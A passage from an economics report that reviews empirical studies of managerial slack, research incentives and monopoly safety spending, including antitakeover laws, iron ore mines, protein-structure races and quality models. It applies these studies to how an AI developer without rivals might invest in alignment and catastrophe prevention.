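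In these models, the managers of an uncontested AI project would face no threat of closure by a rival, and its owner would have few other results to compare theirs with. But the project might serve most of the market, so a cheaper or more reliable system could be worth a great deal to its owner. For capability work and commercial alignment, the project could therefore fall in the first row of the table, where the owner gladly pays a large bonus. Catastrophe-only alignment brings in little extra profit and its success is hard to observe, so an owner interested only in money would have less reason to pay for effort and less evidence on which to base a bonus.

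Theory therefore doesn't settle whether a lack of rivals makes managers slack, and some obvious ways of measuring slack could mislead. In the model of Golan and colleagues, a firm's value can rise while its managers' slack also increases, so a researcher who saw share prices rise after a change in competition could not conclude that managers had started to work harder.

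## How much slack have studies found?

Since share prices are a poor guide to effort, the most useful studies of slack look at what firms pay, which plants they open and close, and how much they produce from given inputs. Ideally, a researcher would free some managers from outside pressure, leave others exposed, and compare the two groups. American states came close to running this experiment in the 1980s, when they passed laws that shielded managers from takeovers. The laws reduced pressure from investors, so their effects show what managers do when they are more secure, whether or not their firms have competitors. Other studies look at industries in which competition changed over time or varied from place to place.

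### Managers with less to fear from takeovers

In a hostile takeover, an outsider buys control of a company against its managers' wishes, and the managers often lose their jobs. This threat gives managers a reason to keep profits up even if their shareholders pay little attention. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty US states passed business combination laws, which made hostile takeovers harder to finance. Buyers at the time often borrowed most of the purchase price and sold some of the company's assets to repay the debt. Under the new laws, a buyer who acquired a large stake without the board's consent had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets.

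*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) used these laws to study how managers behave when they have less to fear. It matched company accounts to Census Bureau records of individual manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995, which gave about 224,000 yearly observations.

The comparison relies on a quirk of American company law. A business combination law covers companies incorporated in the state, wherever their plants are. Suppose two plants stand in New York, and one belongs to a Delaware corporation and the other to a Californian one. Both face the same local economy, but when Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first plant's managers gained protection. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated how much more the protected plants changed than the unprotected ones:

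| Outcome | Sample average | Effect of the law | Effect using 1987–1995 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage of production workers | $7.61 | +1.3% | +0.7% |
| Plants closed or sold each year | 9% | −2.5 points | −1.7 points |
| Plants built or bought each year | 6.5% | −1.9 points | −1.4 points |
| Productivity rank within the industry | – | −1.3 percentiles | −1.3 percentiles |

White-collar pay rose more, by about 4%, although the data on head offices cover only four separate years. Productivity, meaning output from given amounts of labour, capital and materials, fell. Higher wages alone don't explain the decline, because the result was much the same when Bertrand and Mullainathan measured labour in hours instead of pay.

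Owners also earned less. The average plant earned 21% a year on its capital, and the laws lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, or about a twenty-fifth. This is the least reliable of the main results. The estimated drop shrank to 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, once the analysis allowed large and small plants to have different good and bad years.

### Why fewer openings and fewer closures suggest a quiet life

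Many economists had assumed that unsupervised managers build empires, expanding their companies beyond what is profitable because they enjoy running something large. When the threat of a takeover recedes, an empire builder should close fewer plants and open more. A manager who wants a quiet life should also close fewer plants, since closing one means confronting the union and laying people off. But this manager should open fewer plants too, because opening one means finding a suitable project, learning about an unfamiliar business and perhaps upsetting the balance of power among senior colleagues. The predictions of the two theories therefore differ only on openings.

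At the average rates, a group of companies with 100 plants would close or sell 9 a year and build or buy 6.5. With the law's protection, it would close or sell 6.5 and build or buy 4.6. The total number of changes falls by 28%, from 15.5 to 11.1, but the group shrinks at nearly the same pace. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no significant change in the size of protected firms or in their spending on equipment and buildings, which is hard to reconcile with empire building. The higher wages also fit the quiet-life explanation if managers were paying more to avoid conflict with their staff. The one sign of empire building was that the number of head-office employees rose by roughly a tenth.

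Fewer takeovers would by themselves reduce purchases and sales of plants, even if managers' effort didn't change, but they wouldn't explain why companies also built fewer new plants and shut down fewer old ones. The size of the drop in openings is less certain, because a different statistical model put it at 0.8 points instead of 1.9. Bertrand and Mullainathan also conceded that managers might avoid new projects for other reasons, such as fear that failure would expose their lack of ability.

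### Did the laws protect anyone?

The study inspired others that used antitakeover laws to examine how firms behave. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, counted at least 78 of these later papers and argued that many had misread the legal setting.

Much of the trouble is that Bertrand and Mullainathan treated managers as unprotected before the business combination laws, although most were well protected for several of those years. Between 1968 and 1981, 38 states had passed an earlier kind of antitakeover law, which gave managers very strong protection until the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois version in June 1982 and in effect invalidated the rest. In a 2015 draft, Karpoff and Wittry showed how ignoring these laws can mislead, using invented data in which only the earlier laws had any effect. The usual test still found a statistically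 significant effect of business combination laws in 52% of runs, and on average the effect had the wrong sign.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the last column of the table, which covers only the years from 1987 onward, after the earlier laws had lapsed. Bertrand and Mullainathan ran these estimates for an unrelated reason, to check whether it mattered that every firm in their sample had existed in 1987. The effects on wages, openings and closures are smaller in those years but don't disappear, and the effect on productivity is unchanged.

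Other objections apply to the later years as well. Of the 36 states that eventually passed business combination laws, all but Delaware and Texas already had another kind of antitakeover law or passed one at the same time, so it is hard to separate the laws' effects. Some companies also promoted the laws that protected them. In July 1987 Mesa Petroleum announced that it planned to buy a stake in Boeing, and within two weeks Washington State had a business combination law. Karpoff and Wittry list at least 46 companies that promoted such laws, and for them the law was no more an outside event than a defence adopted by their own boards.

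The most fundamental objection is that the laws may have been redundant, because companies can already defend themselves with a poison pill, which dilutes a raider's stake by issuing new rights to every other shareholder. Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, sides with the legal scholars who make this argument. Baker explains in an earlier draft that a board can usually adopt a pill within a single business day, so a company is protected even if it has not adopted one yet. Delaware's highest court approved pills in 1985. If the legal scholars are right, Delaware's 1988 law changed very little for the roughly half of large American companies incorporated there.

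Whether the findings survive these objections depends on the outcome measured. Karpoff and Wittry had company accounts but not the plant records, so they could not repeat the tests on wages, plant openings and plant closures. In their draft, business combination laws at first appeared to lower firms' return on assets by 1.7 percentage points. The effect shrank and lost statistical significance once they accounted for the other laws, the court rulings and the firms that had lobbied. But returns were still lower at firms covered by certain other protections, including laws that expressly allowed poison pills. Karpoff and Wittry concluded that protection from takeovers affects firms, but that business combination laws are a bad measure of that protection.

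Baker is more sceptical. The usual method compares firms in a state that has just passed a law with firms elsewhere, including those in states that passed one earlier. If a law's effects build up over several years, firms in the earlier states are still changing, so they are a poor basis for comparison. Using newer methods designed to avoid this problem, Baker found "scant evidence" of a consistent effect on the outcomes that Karpoff and Wittry had studied.

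These doubts weaken the evidence for slack, but they aren't evidence against it. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether the laws had deterred takeovers. One study that Bertrand and Mullainathan cite found that takeover attempts rose 48% less in states with such laws, and another found little difference. If the laws didn't make managers much safer from takeover, their behaviour afterwards can't show how safe managers behave. The drop in openings and closures would then need another explanation, and nobody has yet supplied one.

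*Enjoying the Quiet Life* (Ikeda, Inoue and Watanabe, 2017) avoids the argument over American law by studying Japanese firms, where friendly shareholders can protect managers. Many Japanese companies hold one another's shares or have other stable shareholders who seldom sell or challenge the management. The study used the size of these holdings to measure how secure managers were. Its sample covers firms listed in Tokyo from 2004 to 2014, according to Uchida's (2018) discussion of the study. Firms with more secure managers made fewer large investments and carried out fewer restructurings, the same combination as in the American plants. Firms were more willing to make such decisions where institutional investors and independent directors watched managers closely.

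The weakness of this evidence is that the companies' protection was not imposed from outside. An old company in a settled industry may have gained friendly shareholders over decades and may also have few new projects worth starting. This could explain the missing investments, but it explains the missing restructurings less well, since a company in a declining business should need more of them.

### When competition makes up for weak owners

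If competition keeps managers working, then a law that weakens shareholders should do little harm in industries where rivals are strong. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, tested this with the same thirty laws. They found that performance fell significantly after the laws in industries with little competition, but hardly changed in competitive ones. Wages, overheads and the cost of inputs rose only where competition was weak. Capital spending did not increase, which again supports the quiet life explanation over empire building.

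They also looked at share prices around the first newspaper reports of each law. Prices fell for firms in uncompetitive industries and barely changed for the others. Because this test compares prices over a few days, it doesn't depend on how well earlier laws had protected managers in the 1970s. But it relies on investors' predictions of what the laws would do, which could have been wrong.

The doubts about business combination laws also apply to the rest of the study. But a mistake about the legal setting could explain the contrast between industries only if it affected the two groups differently. That could have happened if, for example, firms in uncompetitive industries had been slower to adopt their own defences.

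Taken at face value, the results mean that pressure from owners and pressure from competitors partly substitute for each other. A weak board does less harm at a firm with strong rivals, because a badly run firm loses sales whether or not the board notices. A secure monopolist faces pressure only from its owners. Governance would therefore matter more for an AI project without rivals than for a developer in a close race, and if nobody could dismiss the managers of such a project, it would face neither kind of pressure.

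### Iron ore after a century without foreign rivals

Unlike the antitakeover studies, *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz 2005) examines a change in competition itself. The iron mines around the Great Lakes supplied the steelworks of the American Midwest, and no foreign ore had competed in this market for nearly a century. In the early 1980s the world steel market changed, and Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago for much less than the local price. American and Canadian mines suddenly had reason to doubt that they would survive.

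Within a few years the mines had doubled the ore they produced per hour of work. In an earlier draft of the study, Schmitz attributed much of this increase to changes in work rules, the agreements that determine who does which job and how. Under the new rules people worked harder in each hour and did less unnecessary work. Economists usually explain such increases by better technology, more equipment or a more skilled workforce.

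Some of the rise came from closing the least productive mines, which raises the average even if the remaining mines don't change. Schmitz estimated in 1998 that this accounted for only a small part. The vast majority came from more efficient labour, and most of that gain came from the new work rules.

A doubling means that the same ore took half the hours, so for years the mines had used nearly twice the labour they needed. The waste was smaller as a share of total costs, because mines also pay for fuel, machinery and transport. If wages made up 40% of the cost of a tonne, halving the hours would cut that cost by 20%. A saving of that size would still be far larger than any found in the antitakeover studies.

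Not all of this should be attributed to idle managers. Greenwood and Weiss (2013) note in *Mining Surplus* that before the Brazilians arrived, the mining companies and the unions had shared the industry's surplus profit. The workers may have taken part of their share as easier jobs. Managers may have wanted different rules all along but been unable to get them until the union's members feared for their jobs. Stigler would have counted the easier jobs as a benefit to the miners, not as waste.

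The case is strong evidence that competition can greatly increase effort. Productivity rose soon after the threat appeared, and Schmitz compared other countries and found that it rose only where producers faced such a threat. It is less clear whether ordinary competition would have the same effect, because these mines were at risk of closing. Researchers are also more likely to study an industry that reacts dramatically to a crisis.

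### Concrete and banks

The ready-mixed concrete industry is a better test of everyday competition. Concrete has to reach the building site before it sets, so plants sell only to nearby customers, and some towns have many plants while others have few. Plants in more competitive markets tend to be more productive. In *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, Backus (2020) asked whether this is because competition makes plants improve or because it drives out unproductive ones.

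Suppose five plants produce 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 units from the same inputs, an average of 100. If competition forces the least productive plant to close, the average rises to 105, although nobody has worked any harder. Researchers who looked only at averages would mistake this for a reduction in slack.

Backus approached the problem in three ways. He modeled which plants close and corrected the productivity figures for those closures. He also looked at where in the range productivity was higher, since removing the worst plants should raise it mainly at the bottom, while greater effort could raise it throughout. Finally, he checked whether customers in competitive markets shifted more of their business to the most productive plants. He found no sign that competitive markets weeded out more plants or moved more business to the best ones, and concluded that competition raises productivity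 directly.

This makes slack a more plausible explanation for the difference between concrete markets, but it doesn't prove that managers were trying harder. A plant could also become more productive because its owner bought better mixers or concentrated on fewer kinds of concrete.

Berger and Hannan (1998), in *The Efficiency Cost Of Market Power In The Banking Industry*, studied American commercial banks, which sell nearly identical services in many local markets. They found that banks in markets dominated by a few firms had unnecessarily high costs, and that this waste was several times as large as the usual estimate of the harm from high prices.

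The result fits Leibenstein's argument that waste can cost far more than high prices do. Berger and Hannan's evidence is stronger than Leibenstein's, because both of their numbers come from the same banks.

Their measure of competition is weaker. A market with few banks may still be competitive if others could easily enter it, and some concentrated markets may be more expensive to serve. Causation can also run the other way, because an efficient bank can take customers from its rivals until only a few remain. That would make concentrated markets look more efficient and hide some of the slack. Homma, Tsutsui and Uchida (2012), in *Firm Growth and Efficiency in the Banking Industry*, found both effects among large Japanese banks. The more efficient banks grew larger, but concentration made banks less efficient.

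### How large the effects are, and how far they carry

The estimates range from about one percentile of productivity rank in the American plants to a doubling of output per hour in the mines. Much of this range probably reflects differences in how much pressure was missing. The antitakeover laws at most weakened one threat to managers, who still had to worry about competitors, lenders and boards. The mines had gone without foreign competition for nearly a century. An uncontested AI project would face less pressure from rivals than the American manufacturers did, but it would have less time than the mines had to develop bad habits.

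Slack may develop quickly. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimate that protected plants had fallen 0.6 percentiles in the year a law passed, 1.8 a year later, and 2.2 after that. If the laws caused the decline, most of it happened within about two years, soon enough to matter even to a developer with a fairly short lead.

Applying these figures directly to an AI developer would be unwise, because all the studies with direct evidence on productivity or costs cover mature industries whose output can be counted in tonnes of ore, truckloads of concrete or loans. An owner who can see output per hour has some chance of noticing that it has stopped growing, but research on whether an AI system conceals its aims has no comparable measure. Slack in that research could be larger than in a mine and much harder to detect, although researchers who care about the answer for its own sake might need less pressure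 to pursue it.

The firms that slackened kept working. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimate that companies under the new laws still built or bought nearly five plants a year for every hundred they owned, and spent as much on buildings and equipment as before. These companies neglected decisions that were unpleasant and easy to postpone. If an AI project followed the same pattern, routine testing would largely continue, but managers would put off starting difficult new safety research or withdrawing a profitable system that had begun to worry their staff.

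## Can shelter from rivals make research more patient and careful?

The studies of slack mostly measured output that appears quickly, such as tonnes of ore. Research that takes years to succeed, or whose flaws can stay hidden for years, may respond differently to pressure. A manager who could lose the company, the grant or the race has reason to prefer quick results that outsiders can see. Without that pressure, slow research might improve, even if people try less hard at everything else.

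Pressure on a research project can come from investors, from a boss or funder, or from rivals. An AI project without rivals would escape only the pressure from rivals, so it matters which kind of pressure each study examined.

### Investors who can't see the long run

Jeremy Stein (1988) argued in *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* that the threat of a takeover can push managers to sacrifice long-term gains for this year's profit, because shareholders often can't tell why profit is low.

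Suppose a company's shares are worth 100 without changes. A research programme would reduce this year's profit but make the shares worth 106. Investors who see the low profit think the company is equally likely to be investing or failing, and if it is failing, its shares are worth 70. They therefore price the shares at 88. A raider who has found out about the programme can offer 95, and the shareholders, who think this generous, sell for 11 less than the shares are worth. If the chance of such a raid is above 55%, shareholders do better on average when the managers never start the programme. Managers who also fear for their own jobs will decide against it at a lower chance of a raid.

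How bad the problem is depends partly on how much raiders know. A raider with no more information than the shareholders would have no reason to think the shares were undervalued.

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) used a second model to show that managers can neglect the future even when investors aren't fooled. If investors assume that every company has added 5 to its profit by skipping good investments, they read a reported profit of 20 as 15. They would underestimate the profit of a company that had skipped nothing, so each manager skips the investments. The investments are lost, and share prices end up no higher than if every manager had made them.

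Managers can also be biased toward investing too much. *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment in Long-Term Projects* (Bebchuk and Stole, 1994) found that managers invest too little when investors can't see how much they are investing, and too much when investors can see the amount but not how productive it is. A company that publishes its research budget might therefore spend more on research than the results justify.

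This pressure does not depend on having competitors. An AI company with publicly traded shares and a lead no rival could close could still face investors who wanted to know why profit had dropped.

### Room to fail

A boss can also discourage patient work by punishing failure. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) modelled a researcher who can shirk, repeat a familiar method, or explore a new one that will probably fail at first but might be better.

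Suppose 100 researchers each run one project a year for two years. The familiar method succeeds half the time, so if they all use it they produce 100 successes. Each could instead try a new method of their own, which is equally likely to be useless or to succeed 80% of the time. Only 40 would succeed in the first year. In the second year, those 40 would keep the new method and succeed 32 times, while the other 60 would go back to the familiar one and succeed 30 times. The total is 102, so trying new methods is slightly better.

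Now suppose the employer dismisses anyone whose first project fails. With the familiar method, the 100 researchers have 50 successes in the first year and the remaining 50 researchers have 25 in the second, for a total of 75. With the new methods, they have 40 and then 32, for a total of 72. Researchers who are paid for each success will therefore stick to the familiar method, so the dismissal rule leads them to give up the better plan.

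A bonus for success in the first year would make matters worse, since the familiar method is more likely to earn it. Manso found that the best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for early success and rewards later success. Someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who does the reverse. If a new method is especially likely to fail at first, the contract may even pay for early failure, because that failure is then good evidence that the researcher tried something new.

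People may not believe a promise to tolerate failure. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches. The bank set the team a target failure rate of 30%, but only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that the team was still trying to win the bank's acceptance, and that too many failures would prevent this.

In Manso's model, the threat of dismissal discourages both shirking and exploration, so job security helps when researchers would otherwise repeat what they know but does harm when they would otherwise do very little. The model's contract for encouraging exploration also relies on an employer who gives feedback along the way and rewards eventual success. The sheltered managers of a quiet-life company may be allowed to fail without anyone later checking what they achieved.

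### Biologists with five years instead of three

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised Capecchi to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put nearly all the money into the third anyway, knowing that failure would probably end the grant. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice," and in 2007 Capecchi shared a Nobel prize for the work.

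*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to introduce a test of Manso's theory. A typical NIH grant pays for a specified project for three to five years, and renewal depends heavily on results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, selects people rather than projects, and its first appointments usually last five years. It lets researchers change direction, and if it decides not to renew an appointment, it keeps funding them for two more years.

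The institute did what it had promised. About 15% of its investigators lost their appointments at the first review, and how much they had achieved made little measurable difference to the outcome. At the second review, 28% of the rest lost theirs, and this time their achievements did affect the outcome.

Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 investigators whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed between 1993 and 1995. They compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still depended mainly on ordinary grants, giving more weight to those whose records resembled the investigators'. By their preferred estimate, a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number that ranked among the most-cited 1% by 97%. The investigators also moved to newer topics and repeated fewer of their old ones.

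Azoulay and colleagues found that the investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything the same scientist had published before the appointment. They take this as a sign of risk-taking, since a funder that merely picked the best people should not get more failures. But the investigators also published about 39% more papers overall, so the share that flopped may hardly have changed. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different statistical methods. The investigators' change of topics is better evidence that they explored.

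A larger problem is that the institute chose its investigators for their promise, and no statistical weighting can adjust for promise that only the selection panel could see. The investigators also had bigger budgets and published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. The science blog Nintil calls the reported effect perhaps too good to be true and doubts that the model would work beyond a narrow elite. Azoulay and colleagues are also unsure how far the programme could grow. The study makes it plausible that long, forgiving funding produces more breakthroughs among people who are already outstanding, but it can't show how much of the 97% came from the forgiveness.

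The two groups performed about equally well for three years after the appointments, and the Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. An AI project that expected to have no rivals for two years might lose some output to exploration and face rivals again before the benefits arrived. The Hughes investigators also never stopped competing with other laboratories to publish first. Their funder provided the shelter, and an AI project could do the same for its staff whether or not it had rivals.

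### What a bonus draws effort away from

Competition works rather like a bonus for whatever customers and investors can see. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* why such a bonus can backfire when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom discussed whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils in the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and clear writing. Homeowners face the same difficulty with builders, because they can easily tell whether the work finished on time but have more trouble measuring care over details. Contracts for home improvements rarely penalize delay, even though delays are common and unpleasant, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is because commercial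 buyers can specify and check the quality of the work.

Suppose a builder is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how the hours are divided. The homeowner asks for 20 hours on speed and 20 on care, and gets them. If the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing early, the builder works 50 hours and spends them all on speed. The house is finished sooner, but if a careless job is worthless, the homeowner has paid extra for nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract in such a case has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

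The proof assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Most models of incentives leave this assumption out because it doesn't affect their results, but here the result depends on it. If the builder would do nothing without a bonus, removing it cuts the hours spent on speed from 50 to zero without adding any on care, and the house doesn't get built.

Weaker rewards for visible work therefore increase the neglected work only if something else makes people do it. In the first version of the example, the homeowner asks for it and the builder has no reason to refuse. If the owner doesn't care about the neglected work and so doesn't ask for it, it will get done only if the staff value it for its own sake, as a scientist may want to know whether a result is true even when nobody else will check. If neither the owner nor the staff care, weaker rewards produce less work.

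Doing one kind of work can also make the other easier. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach writing, a bonus for test scores would raise both, and removing it would lower both. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that, in such cases, employers should offer stronger rewards for the part they can measure.

Where the tasks do compete for attention, an employer can separate them. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the measurable tasks to one person, with strong rewards, and the tasks that are harder to measure to someone on a steadier salary. A company facing fierce competition could in principle protect its careful work this way, as long as its managers didn't move the second person to the measurable tasks whenever a deadline approached.

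### Racing to publish protein structures

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied rivalry itself in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them and fit a model to the resulting pattern. Spending more time on the crystals or the fitting usually gives a more accurate model.

A team that takes more time also gives others a chance to publish first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of publishing in any given week. Waiting another week then lowers a team's expected citations by about 1%, so more checking is worthwhile only if it improves the paper enough to make up for that loss. A team that knew it had no rival could check for longer.

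The field suits such a study because nearly all the results go into one archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure by objective measures. Hill and Stein combined three of them: how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the model fits data the scientists set aside, and how many parts of the protein bend at improbable angles. None of these depends on how important or interesting the protein is.

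Hill and Stein couldn't observe how much competition a team expected. Their model predicts that important proteins attract more teams, so they estimated each protein's importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure. They based these predictions on what scientists knew before anyone had solved the structure, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers had already mentioned it. The predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in citations, but they also predict races, which Hill and Stein counted when a second team had already submitted the same structure by the time the first team's became public. Proteins near the top of the ranking by predicted citations were over 60% more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom, though even at the top only about one in ten was.

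Teams finished the promising structures more than two months sooner (a typical project took about 21 months from X-ray data to submission), but the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. When Hill and Stein compared projects run by the same senior scientist, the quality gap shrank to about 0.5 standard deviations, and the difference in speed was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The evidence for lower quality is firmer than the evidence for haste, perhaps because the archive doesn't record the months teams spend growing crystals.

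Structures of important proteins might be of lower quality because those proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size made little difference, but size is only one source of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural genomics groups, whose scientists have government funding to solve a wide variety of proteins and less interest in publishing first. Only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, against more than 80% for other scientists. If difficulty were the full explanation, quality should fall just as steeply with importance in these groups, but it fell less steeply. The groups may have had other advantages in solving difficult proteins. Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that avoids this problem, in which they asked scientists in several fields to imagine a project with a randomly assigned level of competition. Those assigned more competition expected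 to work faster and make fewer checks.

This is the best evidence that rivalry can make research less careful, and the structural genomics groups in it come closest to researchers without rivals. But the mission of those groups' funders required accurate structures, so they show what happens when researchers no longer have to race but still have a reason to be accurate. An owner who stopped caring about accuracy once there was no race could get a different result.

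Racing also did less lasting damage in this field than the figures might suggest, because later teams solved many of the poor structures again and eventually recovered most of the lost quality. The main cost was the repeated work, which Hill and Stein put at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. But a developer that releases a dangerous AI system after a hurried test may not be able to repeat the test in time.

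### Do sheltered companies invent more?

Shelter seems to help some careful work and harm some ordinary management, so it could make a company more or less inventive. Two prominent studies of American patents reached opposite conclusions. Julian Atanassov reported in 2013 that companies in states with new antitakeover laws later obtained fewer patents, with fewer citations per patent. Thomas Chemmanur and Xuan Tian reported in 2018 that companies with more defences against takeover innovated more.

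Atanassov relied on state laws, and Karpoff, Wittry and Baker have questioned the value of such laws as evidence. Chemmanur and Tian compared companies whose shareholders had narrowly voted to remove a takeover defence with those whose shareholders had narrowly voted to keep it. Chance largely decides a vote that close, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. This makes their comparison more convincing than Atanassov's, but it covers only companies whose shareholders were almost evenly divided, where the defences may have done little harm or good before the vote. Their finding is consistent with studies Manso cites, which found more innovation where labour laws made it hard to dismiss employees, and at young companies whose investors tolerated failure.

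The amount of shelter may matter as well. In 1996 Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati surveyed 264 departments of two multinational companies. They asked managers how badly output would suffer if they lost a tenth of their staff's time or of their budget, and treated a smaller expected loss as a sign of more slack. Departments with a moderate amount of slack innovated most. Nohria and Gulati argued that spare resources allow people to experiment but also make managers less strict about ending projects that aren't working. The study relied on managers' own reports, and a department's slack could result from its past innovations as well as lead to new ones. Even so, their explanation would account for both patent results if some companies started with too little slack and others with too much.

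Although the two patent studies disagree overall, both found better results for companies in competitive industries. The laws did less harm there in Atanassov's study, and defences did more good there in Chemmanur and Tian's. Both results suggest that managers make better use of freedom from investor pressure when they still have competitors. An uncontested AI project would have none, so Chemmanur and Tian's favourable result is a poor guide to how it would behave.

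## How much would a monopolist spend on safety?

A developer without rivals would decide how much to spend on safety based on how much of the benefit its owner can collect. Customers may pay more for a system they trust, but the owner collects nothing from everyone else who benefits from a lower risk of disaster.

### Safety that customers value

In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), Michael Spence studied a monopolist that chooses both the price and the quality of its product. Safety is part of quality if buyers care about it. A monopolist may provide too little or too much safety, depending on which buyers care most.

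Suppose a monopolist sells 10 units, all at the same price. The buyers are ranked on a scale v, from 0 for the most eager to 10 for the one barely willing to buy, and an extra unit of safety is worth 8 − 0.4v to buyer v. It is worth 8 to the most eager buyer and 4 to the last one, so the monopolist can charge only 4 more without losing the last buyer, which brings in an extra 40. But the average buyer values the improvement at 6, so it is worth 60 to all of them together. If the improvement costs 50 in total, the monopolist won't provide it, even though it is worth more than that to the buyers.

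Now suppose the last buyers care most, and the improvement is worth 2 + 0.4v. The monopolist can charge 6 more and collect 60, so it spends the 50, although the buyers value the improvement at only 40 in total.

An AI monopolist could provide too little safety or too much. If its keenest customers are hospitals that rely on its system every day, and its last customers are casual users who hardly notice an error, it will provide too little. If its last customers are instead banks that hold back because they fear errors, it has a strong reason to reassure them, perhaps stronger than the benefit justifies. These comparisons take the number of buyers as given, so they leave out Arrow's point that a monopolist has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of research.

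Spence attributed the problem to prices, which reflect what the last buyer would pay for quality, whereas a regulator who wanted to correct the monopolist would need to know the average over all buyers. Capping the price can make things worse, because the monopolist then can't collect even the 40. *Entry and Product Quality Under Price Regulation* (Beil, Kaserman and Ford, 1995) credits Spence with showing that a price-regulated monopoly supplies too little quality.

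Buyers may also value safety without buying more because of it. *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency* (Sibly, 2003) gives the example of households that want high water pressure in case of fire but don't use more water when they have it. A company that charges by the litre therefore gains little from raising the pressure, and under common assumptions about costs it will keep the pressure too low. An AI developer that charges by use would have the same weak incentive to provide safeguards that matter only in a rare emergency.

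### An AI provider and its business customers

Many people use AI through another company's product, such as a travel agency's chatbot. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. Both companies can make such accidents rarer by collecting more safety-training data. The provider's data help every business, while an agency's own data help only that agency but suit its needs better.

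The businesses in this model spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins customers from its competitors, so part of its gain is their loss. Tsoy's formulas imply that if two businesses sell moderately similar products, a cut in one's accident costs is worth a third more to that business than to the industry. With five businesses, the cut is worth 2.3 times as much to the business as to the industry. But adding competitors doesn't make each business invest more, because each then sells less and has less to gain from lower costs.

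The provider may invest too little because it bargains over its fee with each business and keeps only part of what its safety work saves them. Suppose the two sides split the gains equally, the provider charges a flat fee, and its data carry over moderately well to the businesses' tasks. In the simplest case, the provider collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The businesses make up the shortfall themselves, at greater expense.

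In an informal extension with several providers, Tsoy finds that competition lowers the fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. If that is right, an AI project without rivals would invest about as much in safety as a developer with rivals. It might even invest more, because in the same model a provider's return on safety work grows with the number of businesses that use its system. Dividing those businesses among several providers should therefore reduce what each one invests.

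All this concerns commercial alignment. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only errors that become steadily rarer with more training data.

### Harm to everyone else

Suppose an AI disaster would wipe out the whole AI industry, worth $1 trillion, and do $100 trillion of damage in all. Cutting the probability of disaster by one percentage point is worth $1 trillion to society. A monopolist that owns the whole industry gains $10 billion from the same cut. If three equal firms share the industry, the firm that makes the cut gains about $3.3 billion, because two-thirds of the industry's benefit goes to its rivals.

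Monopoly therefore reduces the ratio of social to private benefit from about 300 to 100. A monopolist would take precautions that cost up to $10 billion per percentage point, while one of three firms would take only those that cost up to $3.3 billion. Neither would take a precaution that costs more than $10 billion per point, although society would gain from any that costs less than $1 trillion.

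How much each would spend in total depends on how quickly further precautions become less effective. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1/(10 + s), where s is the spending on safety in billions of dollars. It starts at 10%, falls to 5% after the first $10 billion, and reaches 1% only after $90 billion. To keep the comparison simple, let only one firm's system be dangerous. An owner interested only in money will spend until another dollar reduces the expected loss by less than a dollar:

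| Whose loss counts | Size of the loss | Spending on safety | Remaining chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three equal firms | $333 billion | $8 billion | 5.5% |
| A monopolist | $1 trillion | $22 billion | 3.2% |
| Society | $100 trillion | $306 billion | 0.3% |

The monopolist spends more than twice as much on safety as the competing firm, but it still accepts ten times the risk that society would choose.

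The monopolist's advantage may be somewhat larger than threefold. In the market used earlier, three firms competing on quantity would earn 100 each and a monopolist would earn 400, so the monopolist would have four times as much to lose as each of them.

Fear of losing customers can make competing firms more careful than a monopolist about accidents that the industry would survive, even though each has less reason to prevent a catastrophe. If a scandal drove half of one firm's customers to its two rivals, that firm would lose about $167 billion of its $333 billion. A monopolist's customers have no rival to turn to, so the monopolist would lose as much only if at least a sixth of them gave up AI altogether. When any of several firms could cause a catastrophe, each also has to consider the others' precautions, as in models of AI races.

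### Making the developer pay

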